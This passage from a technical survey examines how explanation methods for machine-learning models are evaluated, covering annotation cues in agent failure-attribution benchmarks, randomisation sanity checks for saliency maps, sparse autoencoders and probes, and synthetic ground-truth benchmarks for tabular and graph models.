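Even correct annotations can produce a misleading score if they are easy to guess. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found this problem in benchmarks for explaining why AI agents fail. In these benchmarks, a language model, called the judge, reads the log of a failed run and names the step or agent responsible. A high score should mean that the judge checked the faulty step against the rest of the log. In many runs, the benchmark's developers caused the failure by injecting an error, so they know where it is, but the injection can leave traces that make it easy to guess.

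Xu and Gao propose four tests. In the table, GPT-4.1 is an older OpenAI model used as the judge, and ALFAgent and AFTraj are sets of failed runs.

| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input restriction | Predict the annotation from only part of the log | A simple classifier that read each step in isolation found the annotated step in all 311 ALFAgent runs; GPT-4.1 found 58.8% |
| Cue following | Move a cue, leave the error in place and see whether the judge's answers change | On ALFAgent, judges trained on the annotations lost 31 to 99 percentage points; untrained judges lost at most 9 |
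| Residual accuracy | Score the judge only on runs that the simple predictor gets wrong | On AFTraj, GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that a similar classifier missed |
| Aggregation | Change the mix of failures or the metric | On AFTraj, the classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3% overall, but the classifier led by 17.6 points on injected errors and GPT-4.1 by 34.5 on natural ones |

The cue in the second test is a side effect of injecting the error. In the ALFAgent logs, the agent's written reasoning stops after the injected error, so choosing the last step with reasoning is correct in 310 of 311 runs. Judges trained on these annotations scored at least 99.7% and would look like excellent debuggers on the leaderboard, but their scores collapsed when Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning.

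The choice of metric can also hide a large difference between methods. In Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents in a conversation were at fault, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on F1 and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When Xu and Gao counted only answers that named exactly the right agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

Xu and Gao acknowledge that the classifier's perfect result on ALFAgent is ambiguous. The faulty step may carry traces of the injection, or it may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader could spot it from that step alone. In either case, a high score doesn't show that the judge compared steps. The audit also treats the released annotations as correct, so a judge that names a different but equally valid cause loses points.

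The same kind of check works for heat maps. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) averaged the outlines of all the pneumothoraces in its training and validation data and used this one average, which depends on neither the model nor the image being explained, as the "explanation" for every test image. It scored 0.142 on a measure of overlap (the area under the precision-recall curve), as well as or better than most of the explainers, whose scores ranged from 0.024 to 0.224. This weakens Ju and colleagues' reason for giving a match some weight, because a map can match human marks just by highlighting the places where the condition usually appears. A tester should at least report how far an explainer beats such an average.

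### Uses of human marks

Comparing heat maps with human marks measures their plausibility, which matters if radiologists will use them. It can also expose a bad model if the tester already has good reason to trust the explainer. If e equals a_f, explainer error is zero, leaving only model error and label error. In one X-ray that MedicalPatchNet wrongly classified as a pneumothorax, the map of its exact contributions traced the chest tube, which would give a developer good reason to suspect a shortcut. Grad-CAM and two related explainers, applied to the standard network, also highlighted the tube.

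Such maps are much less useful for warning that a particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per model from hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. For each positive prediction, they measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest, then tested whether concentration was higher for correct predictions than for false alarms. For DenseNet-121, concentration separated the two with a score of 0.484 at the hospital where the model was trained and 0.618 at the hospitals in Hanoi, where 0.5 is chance.

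In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's positive predictions were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated heat maps reduced this to 50.3%, but keeping the half the network was most confident in reduced it to 42.1%. At the training hospital, selecting by heat map raised the share of false alarms slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Their measure is coarse because a model that relied on a chest tube, which lies inside the chest, would still get a high value. Comparing each heat map with an outline of the finding itself might detect more errors. But a radiologist would have to read the X-ray to draw the outline, and would then know whether the prediction was right.

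## What does a check with a randomised model establish?

An average of many annotators' outlines can match human marks well, but it doesn't depend on the model, so a developer can't learn anything about a particular network from it. Randomisation checks are meant to catch explainers whose output doesn't depend on the model. The tester randomises the model, explains the same input again and compares the two explanations. This requires no reference explanation or human annotation.

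### Two ways to scramble a model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, the tester replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, from the output down to the input. After each step, the tester computes a new heat map for the same picture and measures how similar it is to the original map. In a variant, the tester randomises only one layer.

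In the second check, the tester shuffles the training labels, trains a new network of the same design on them, and compares its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained the networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures.

The experiments used Inception v3, an ImageNet network that the researchers randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

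| Explainer | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still highlights most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Object stays visible, signs change | Object stays visible, signs change |

Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as they pass back through the layers. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's, and its output also hardly changed when the weights were random.

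For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depends on whether the tester keeps the signs of the pixel scores. If the tester ignores them, the ranking of the pixels stays similar, but if the tester keeps them, the rank correlation falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail, and that explainers which fail are no use for debugging a model.

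### Why an edge detector looks like a heat map

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no model and no training data, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some heat maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

Part of the resemblance comes from the input image. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient for that pixel. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, background pixels have the value zero, so the product there is zero whatever the network has learned, and the map keeps the shape of the digit.

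Convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter at every position, also contributes. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that applies one filter, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The effect is easy to see with a single row of pixels. Suppose the filter multiplies each pixel by −3 and both its neighbours by 2, and the brightness drops from 4 to 1. The filter's result is positive everywhere except at the last bright pixel, where it is 2·4 − 3·4 + 2·1 = −2. Because the network sets that one result to zero, the gradient changes at that pixel and its neighbours:

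| Brightness | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Away from the edge, the gradient is constant and the map is flat. A filter with other weights would give other values, but they could still vary from place to place only near the edge. A heat map can therefore outline a bird even if the network is untrained. The map is still accurate, since it shows the exact gradients of the untrained network.

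### What a failure proves

The gradient of a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do, so the gradient passes the check. An explainer that returns (w₂, w₁) credits each feature with the other one's weight, but it also passes because its output changes with the weights too. Even an explainer that returns fresh random numbers every time passes. Passing shows that an explanation changes when the model does, not that it is faithful.

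A failure can reveal more, but only with an extra premise. Let f be the trained model and f̃ the scrambled one, with explanations e and ẽ and correct attributions a and ã. By the triangle inequality,

‖a − ã‖ ≤ ‖e − a‖ + ‖e − ẽ‖ + ‖ẽ − ã‖

If the correct attributions for the two models are 10 apart and the explanations are only 2 apart, the explainer's errors on the two models must add up to at least 8. But if the correct attributions are also 2 apart, both explanations may be exact. The test measures only the distance between the explanations, ‖e − ẽ‖, so the tester has to assume that the distance between the correct attributions, ‖a − ã‖, is large.

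The labelling rule doesn't appear in the inequality, so this check, like a removal test, doesn't penalise an explainer for revealing a shortcut.

### When the two models really do have similar explanations

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) disputes the assumption that a correct map must change when the model is randomised. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the picture at all, it responds to the digit, so a correct map would highlight the digit for both the random and the trained network. Photographs in ImageNet often show one centred object, which may have a similar effect. In causal terms, the choice of task is a confounder, because it affects both what the trained model learns and which pictures the tester explains.

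Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained and a random network should rely on different parts of the picture:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit.
- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes.

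On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks. In the last two, where the researchers knew which object determined the label, the trained network's maps highlighted that object. For the espresso and the baboon, the random network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's covered only the espresso. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation on the basis of this check. They suspect that even a carefully designed version of the check may be too weak to rank explainers.

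Their evidence consists of example maps that readers must judge by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Still, the maps are enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation does not depend on the model. They don't show that it is sensitive to the model on the original tasks. On those tasks, the plain gradient, which gives a network's slopes exactly, changed when the weights were randomised, so the slopes had changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values, did not show this. The two results are consistent if guided backpropagation can show which object a network relies on but often misses changes in how the network uses that object.

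Akhavan Rahnama counts randomisation checks among the evaluations that suffer from the blame problem, so a bad result may be due to the model rather than the explainer. For example, a network trained on shuffled labels has to memorise which arbitrary label belongs to which picture in order to reproduce 95% of them. The pictures have black backgrounds and differ only in the strokes of the digits, so a faithful map of this network should highlight strokes too.

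Shuffling every label is also an extreme change. When 10% of the labels in the bird-and-dog data were wrong, heat maps for the mislabelled pictures were similar to those from a model trained on correct labels. An explainer can therefore pass the check with shuffled labels and still fail to reveal an ordinary amount of label error.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to randomising the layers from the top down because this leaves the lower layers intact until late in the test. Until then, the network is g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the intact lower layers and g for the randomised upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, g(φ(x)) can't either, whatever weights g has. If φ doesn't respond to 80 of 100 pixels, a faithful explainer gives those 80 pixels zero both before and after g is randomised. Its two maps must therefore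 resemble each other, and it does worse on the test than an explainer that fills those pixels with noise.

Binder and colleagues kept the first layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and randomised everything above layer 12. They then explained the model with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP treated a lake surface, skin and grass as irrelevant both before and after randomisation, and the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed visible. They also found that randomising one layer of ResNet-34 can leave its outputs for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the originals. ResNets have connections that carry signals past each block of layers, so scrambling a block removes only part of the computation, and a faithful explanation should stay largely the same.

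The problem here is that the randomised model is less random than the test assumes. But intact layers can't explain why guided backpropagation's maps for Inception v3 looked the same even after every layer had random weights. Convolution and the discarded signs are more plausible explanations.

Binder and colleagues have a further reason to distrust the check. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored badly on it, but clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on a removal test that replaced patches with blurred ones. This disagreement does not show which test is wrong. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to individual pixels, so even an exact gradient may not predict the effect of blurring a whole patch.

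### Noise that looks like sensitivity

The similarity measure has faults of its own. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two maps A and B patch by patch. Without two small constants that prevent division by zero, the formula is

SSIM = [2μ_A μ_B / (μ_A² + μ_B²)] · [2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance between the two maps. A low value counts as good, because it means that scrambling the model changed the map. Suppose both maps have the same mean and a variance of 1. Two smooth maps with a covariance of 0.6 get an SSIM of 0.6. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero and get 0, which is better. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, no pair of maps has a lower expected score than an uncorrelated pair.

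Gradients in deep networks often vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise. The gradient may therefore pass the check partly because it is rough, rather than because it depends on what the network learned. Running an explainer twice on the unchanged model would show whether it returns random numbers, but would not reveal this problem with the gradient, which is the same every time.

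The result also depends on other choices by the tester. Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients failed when the tester took absolute values and passed when the tester kept the signs. The tester must also decide how much change is enough. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts an explainer as sensitive to a layer if the SSIM falls below 0.99. By that standard, an explainer would pass if its maps before and after randomisation had a similarity of 0.98, although most people could hardly tell them apart.

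Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also presents. The smooth version uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise on the result. The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, so it needs neither a similarity measure to compare maps nor an order for randomising the layers. Hedström and colleagues report that the repaired checks are more reliable.

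The efficient version handles noise, since a random map is about as complex before the scrambling as after it and so shows no rise. It cannot detect the explainer that swaps two weights, because (w₂, w₁) is exactly as complex as (w₁, w₂). It also adds the assumption that a faithful explanation becomes more complex when the model is scrambled. Suppose complexity is measured by entropy, which is higher when an explanation spreads credit more evenly. A trained model that uses four features equally has the correct attribution (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which has the maximum entropy of 2 bits. If the correct attribution for the scrambled model happens to be (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy falls to 1.36 bits, and a faithful explainer fails the check.

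### Scoring features inside a language model

Researchers have since applied the check to explanations of what happens inside language models. At each word of a text, a layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild this list by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, is active for one recognisable thing, such as legal terms or DNA sequences.

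A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of latents, too many to read by hand, so researchers let language models do the work:

1. A describer reads texts on which the latent is highly active and writes a short description.
2. A predictor reads the description and some new texts, and predicts which of them activate the latent.
3. The score measures how often the predictions are right.

A low score can come from a bad description, a predictor error or the latent itself. Suppose a latent is active for rivers, but only in French text. If the describer writes "names of rivers", the description is too broad, and the predictor will wrongly choose English texts about the Thames. Even with the right description, the predictor can fail to recognise the Lot as a river. And if the latent is active for rivers, semicolons and the word "Tuesday", no short description could score well.

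The mix of texts in the test also affects the score. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, uses 14 texts per latent, four chosen because the latent is active on them and ten chosen at random. If the latent is inactive on all ten, a predictor that always answers "inactive" is right 71% of the time, compared with 50% if the test had equal numbers of active and inactive texts.

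A high score shows that the description predicts when the latent is active. Whether the language model learned anything in training, or uses the latent for anything, is a separate matter. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the score can tell the difference. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several scrambled versions:

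- Pythia as it was before any training.
- Pythia with random weights of the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or part of a word) at the input.
- As a control, the trained model with new random numbers in place of the embedding every time a token occurred.

The scores cover 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. The predictor received texts with certain tokens marked and classified the marks as correctly or incorrectly placed. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

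Unlike Adebayo and colleagues, who compared the heat maps themselves, Heap and colleagues compare scores, and different explanations can get the same score. The descriptions may have been accurate for both the trained and the random model. The experiment therefore tests the score, and shows that a high average is not evidence of learned computation.

The latents did differ in a way the score didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it stayed low, and many latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

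### Why random weights leave readable features

Words are a sparse kind of input, since any one text contains only a few of the many words in a language. Suppose a vector z records which few things are present, and a matrix D turns z into the model's input, x = Dz. A random layer W then produces

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same sparse z determines the result. An autoencoder can find a latent for the word "serendipitous" because the random layer turns that word's embedding into the same vector every time. In the control, the embedding changes at every occurrence, so the autoencoder has no consistent vector to find.

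Real networks also contain non-linear steps. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data through a small random network with such steps, and the sparse structure survived. They also found signs that random networks can make data look sparser than it was, even when the input is Gaussian noise. They don't settle which effect matters more in language models. In either case, the language model needs no training for the readable latents to appear, just as edges can appear in the heat map of an untrained image network.

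The explanation fits an earlier chess result that Heap and colleagues discuss, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A network has to compute a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, because the input does not contain it explicitly the way text input contains a word.

If this is right, a score based on known concepts should separate trained from random models better than one that is high for any easily described pattern. Karvonen and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on a one-billion-parameter version of Pythia. One of their tests, sparse probing, finds the latents that best separate texts with a given concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. It then measures how accurately a simple classifier can tell the texts apart using those latents. In another test, they train a classifier on male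 professors and female nurses, switch off the latents connected with gender, and check whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart.

Autoencoders from the trained model did significantly better on both tests, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. The random model scored higher on one supervised test, which switches off the latents for one class and checks that classifiers for the other classes are unaffected. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because classifiers for the random model start from a lower accuracy and the test was not designed to compare different models.

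The same caution applies to the favourable results. A classifier that uses all the activations, with no autoencoder, was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Some of the trained model's advantage on sparse probing therefore comes from the extra usable information in its activations, not from the quality of the autoencoder.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid that difficulty by keeping the trained language model and randomising part of the explainer. An autoencoder approximates the activations x as

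x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where the encoder computes how active each latent is (z) and the decoder stores each latent's direction (d). Korznikov and colleagues built three handicapped versions. One has random directions that never change. Another has random encoder weights that never change, so chance largely decides which texts activate each latent. In the "soft-frozen" version, the directions can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

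They trained these on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and reported that the baselines nearly matched ordinary autoencoders:

| Measure | Partly random baseline | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The editing test copies some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

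These figures are less damaging to sparse autoencoders than they look, because the strongest baseline, the soft-frozen one, is far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two unrelated directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore turn a soft-frozen latent a long way towards a meaningful direction, and it can also change the encoder freely.

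The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they did worse. On causal editing, random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 and a random encoder scored 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained autoencoder. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. On sparse probing, random directions matched full training at 0.70, but probing uses only the encoder's output, and that encoder had been trained. The random encoder reached 0.65, the same figure Karvonen and colleagues give for probing individual raw activations in that layer.

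The experiment nevertheless supports the narrower claim that an autoencoder can score highly without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. In a simpler version of the test, they counted the directions that an autoencoder matched with a cosine above 0.8. A soft-frozen latent could hardly ever meet that standard, yet soft-frozen autoencoders score almost as high as ordinary ones on the benchmarks.

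This is consistent with Karvonen and colleagues' results. Sparse probing scores change when the language model loses information, but they change much less when the autoencoder divides the same information differently. To check whether a dictionary contains the model's own units, we need a test that is sensitive to how the information is divided.

### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant activity because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. The paper addresses methods that find explanations in networks known to contain nothing to explain.

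The tester first chooses a measure of how good an explanation is and computes it for the trained network. The tester then makes B random versions of the network, applies the same method to each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If four of them do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is 5/101, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

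The paper applies this to probes, simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. In the first experiment, a probe predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. At every layer, it did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish trained BERT from 100 versions with random weights. When the probe identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

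With 1,000 sentences and this kind of probe, the accuracy gave no significant evidence that training had added anything. BERT may still contain information about sentiment. Even a random network passes on a good deal of information about which words are in the review, and a probe can learn from it that "superb" is a good sign. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the network with information that was already in its input.

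What the test can establish depends on which parts of the network are randomised. In a third experiment, a probe estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The random versions kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the activations after the random layers still accounted for about 38%. The last layers of the trained model did significantly better than that, which is evidence that the layers themselves had learned some geography. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether any part of the model had learned geography, and the trained embeddings alone might have been enough for a significant result.

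## Does a synthetic dataset tell us what the model should be using?

A comparison with random networks can show that training added something, but not which features the trained network relies on. Researchers who want a known answer often generate the data themselves. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, describe the usual procedure for networks that classify graphs, and it is much the same for tables and images:

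1. Choose or generate a dataset in which the features that determine the label are known.
2. Train a model on it until it is highly accurate on new cases.
3. Run the explainer on the trained model.
4. Measure how closely the explanations match the known features.

A synthetic dataset gives a data reference without annotators' mistakes, so label error largely disappears from the equation in the first section. Model error remains because the trained model may not follow the rule that generated the labels.

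### Three generators for tables

Akhavan Rahnama examines four labelling rules that Jianbo Chen and colleagues published in 2018. In three of them, each input has ten independent, normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1. A formula gives a score s, and the probability of label 1 is proportional to eˢ. The reference is the set of features in the formula.

| Task | Score s | Reference |
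|---|---|---|
| XOR | x₁x₂ | Features 1 and 2 |
| Orange skin | x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4 | Features 1 to 4 |
| Nonlinear additive | −100 sin(2x₁) + 2\|x₂\| + x₃ + e^(−x₄) | Features 1 to 4 |

Akhavan Rahnama objects that these references are the same for every input. In orange skin, suppose x₁ is 2, x₂ is 0.1 and the other features are 0. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 4, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 0.01. A good explanation should give x₂ almost no credit, even if the model has learned the rule perfectly, but the reference treats the two features alike.

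In the nonlinear additive rule, the first term ranges from −100 to 100, and the other three together rarely exceed 10. A model that uses only x₁ would therefore pick the more likely label about 99% of the time. A faithful explanation of that model would name only x₁ and omit the other three features in the reference.

Seneca-RC (Guidotti, 2021) computes a separate reference for each input. It generates labels from a polynomial, which may include sines and cosines. As Akhavan Rahnama describes it, the method then finds the point on the model's decision boundary closest to the input and uses the polynomial's slopes at that point as the reference. Suppose the polynomial is x₁² + x₂² − 4, so the correct boundary is a circle of radius 2. For the input (3, 4), the closest point on the circle is (1.2, 1.6), and the slopes there are (2.4, 3.2).

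The reference takes the boundary point from the model but the slopes from the rule. If a badly trained model ignores x₂ and separates the classes at x₁ = 2, the closest boundary point is (2, 4) and the reference becomes (4, 8). This gives x₂ twice as much credit as x₁, although the model doesn't use x₂.

This problem doesn't arise if nobody trains a model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that Guidotti's original study explained rule-based classifiers instead of trained ones. The rule that labels the data is then also the model, so the data reference and the model reference are the same.

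The third generator, from the OpenXAI benchmark, draws points from several Gaussian clusters. Each cluster has a random mask that determines which features can affect the label there, and the mask is the reference for every point in the cluster. Akhavan Rahnama trained a small neural network on four such clusters and drew the references as arrows over the network's decision regions. In the top-left cluster, the mask gives the horizontal feature no importance, but the network's nearest decision boundary separates points by that feature.

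If different rules apply in different clusters, the network needs a point's horizontal position to apply the right rule. How important that makes the feature depends on the size of the change. Deep inside a cluster, a small horizontal step may change nothing, so a gradient of zero would be correct, but a step long enough to reach the next cluster could change the label. The figure shows that the mask is not a safe reference for every explainer, but not that it is wrong for all of them.

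### Perfect accuracy from a different rule

Graph neural networks take a graph as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and repeatedly update each node using information from its neighbours. Many of their benchmarks attach a small known shape, called a motif, to a random graph. The label depends on the motif, so the motif's nodes or edges are the reference.

In the BA2Motif dataset, graphs in one class contain a "house", a square with a triangle on top, and graphs in the other contain a ring of five nodes. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three types of network on this dataset, and all three classified every training and test graph correctly. Both shapes have five nodes, but the house has six edges and the ring has five. A node therefore has 2.08 edges on average in every graph with a house and exactly 2 in every graph with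 a ring, so a network can separate the classes perfectly without recognising either shape.

The researchers scored the same explanations against two references. One marks the motif, and the other marks the nodes with more than three edges, which raise the average. They produced the explanations with integrated gradients and CAM, which computes each node's contribution to the output. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

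| Network | Integrated gradients: motif | Integrated gradients: edge count | CAM: motif | CAM: edge count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

For GIN, the score for integrated gradients drops from perfect to worse than chance when only the reference changes. Someone who tested them on GESN with the usual reference would have given a low score to what may be a perfect explanation.

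The researchers conclude that GESN relies on the edge count and the other two networks on the motif. The evidence for GESN is good, since both explainers match the edge-count reference perfectly. It is weaker for GC, whose explanations on this dataset also fit the edge count better than the motif. On another dataset, the two explainers support opposite conclusions about GIN. The method is also partly circular, because it uses explainers to determine what the networks do. A more direct test would be to take a graph with a ring and add one edge elsewhere. This raises the average to 2.08 without creating a house, so the prediction of a network that relies on the average should change.

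The 2025 benchmark by Fontanesi and colleagues takes its motifs from real molecules and keeps only patterns that this type of network can detect. This excludes references that no such network could learn, which are one cause of model error. But a network that can learn a motif may still learn something else that predicts the label equally well.

### Pitfalls on graphs

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer questioned the standard graph benchmarks. A later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), lists the pitfalls they identified, and other researchers have since found examples of several of them.

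A network can learn to recognise one motif and predict the other class by default through its bias term, in which case nothing in the input supports the default prediction. *DT+GNN* (2022) shows this with a graph network built from decision trees, whose rules people can read. Trained to tell houses from rings, the network learned to recognise houses and treated rings as "not houses". Its explanations matched the reference for houses but not for rings.

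Another is redundant evidence, where part of a motif is enough for a correct prediction. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several types of node, the square or the triangle inside the house predicted the label almost as well as the whole house. If a network relies only on the triangle, a faithful explanation will omit two of the house's five nodes.

A third pitfall is a reference that an explainer can match without examining the model. Personalised PageRank ranks nodes by how often a random walk from the node in question visits them, so it depends only on the graph. In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) found that it nevertheless performed best on synthetic benchmarks, while gradient-based explainers did better on tasks with more complex graphs. This resembles the result for the averaged radiologists' outlines, which beat most heat maps.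 A high score on these synthetic benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

The last pitfall is that the network may have learned the task badly, or its design may force it to process nodes outside the motif. In either case, an explanation that contains only the motif is unfaithful to the network.

To avoid these problems, Faber and colleagues designed three new tests, called infection, community and negative evidence. In the infection test, the reference explanation for a node is the path to it from the nearest infected node (*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, 2024). According to the 2023 review, gradient-based explainers had mixed results, two explainers designed for graphs did poorly, and none succeeded on all three tests.

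GNNExplainer has a weakness with negative evidence, which *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) traces to the method's design. GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to support the network's prediction. If strengthening an edge always lowers the score for the predicted class, the best weight for that edge is 0. An irrelevant edge can also end up at 0, because the usual version of the method penalises large explanations. A reader therefore can't tell evidence against the prediction from an edge that doesn't matter. Training the network better would not fix this, because the problem is in the explainer. Running GNNExplainer again with the other class as its target can reveal the negative evidence.

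In *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) built a data generator that follows Faber and colleagues' advice. They report that leading explainers fail when the reference explanation contains many nodes and edges. That could be a weakness of the explainers, but a larger motif also gives a network more opportunities to rely on only part of it. According to the 2023 review, the explainer SubgraphX did best on the generated graphs, but gradient-based explainers did best on three real datasets adapted to have a unique explanation.

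### A feature that helps only by cancelling noise

Even when a model has learned the best possible rule, researchers can disagree about the reference. The suppressor variables from the first section are the clearest case. Let the signal z and the noise d be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

x₁ = z + d,  x₂ = d,  y = z

The model x₁ − x₂ predicts y exactly. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, which has an average squared error of 0.5. Adding x₂ removes this error, even though x₂ has zero correlation with y.

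Suppose z = 1 and d = 2, so the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. Four reasonable references give different answers:

| Reference | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature alone related to the label? | Yes | No |
| The model's coefficients | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley values, interventional version | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values, observational version | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The values in the last row are averages over the two orders in which x₁ and x₂ can be learned. Learning x₂ first leaves the expected output at 0, because x₂ alone carries no information about z. Learning it second lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, so on average x₂ gets −0.25. Even the rule that gives credit for information gives the suppressor, x₂, a nonzero score, because x₂ is informative once x₁ is known.

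Haufe, Wilming and colleagues choose the reference in the first row and count any importance for x₂ as a fault. They are concerned about how people will use the explanation. If y is a disease and x₂ is the electrical noise in a sensor, a doctor who reads that x₂ is important may start looking for a biological link that doesn't exist. Those who want a model reference would call an explanation unfaithful if it omitted x₂. They can argue that the engineer who maintains the sensors needs to know that the model uses x₂. If the noise sensor fails and always reports zero, the model returns z + d, and its average squared error rises from 0 to 1, twice that of the best model that uses only x₁.

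A benchmark that uses the first reference can therefore penalise an explainer for being faithful. If the benchmark uses one of the other references, the doctor can still reach the wrong conclusion from an explainer that scores well.

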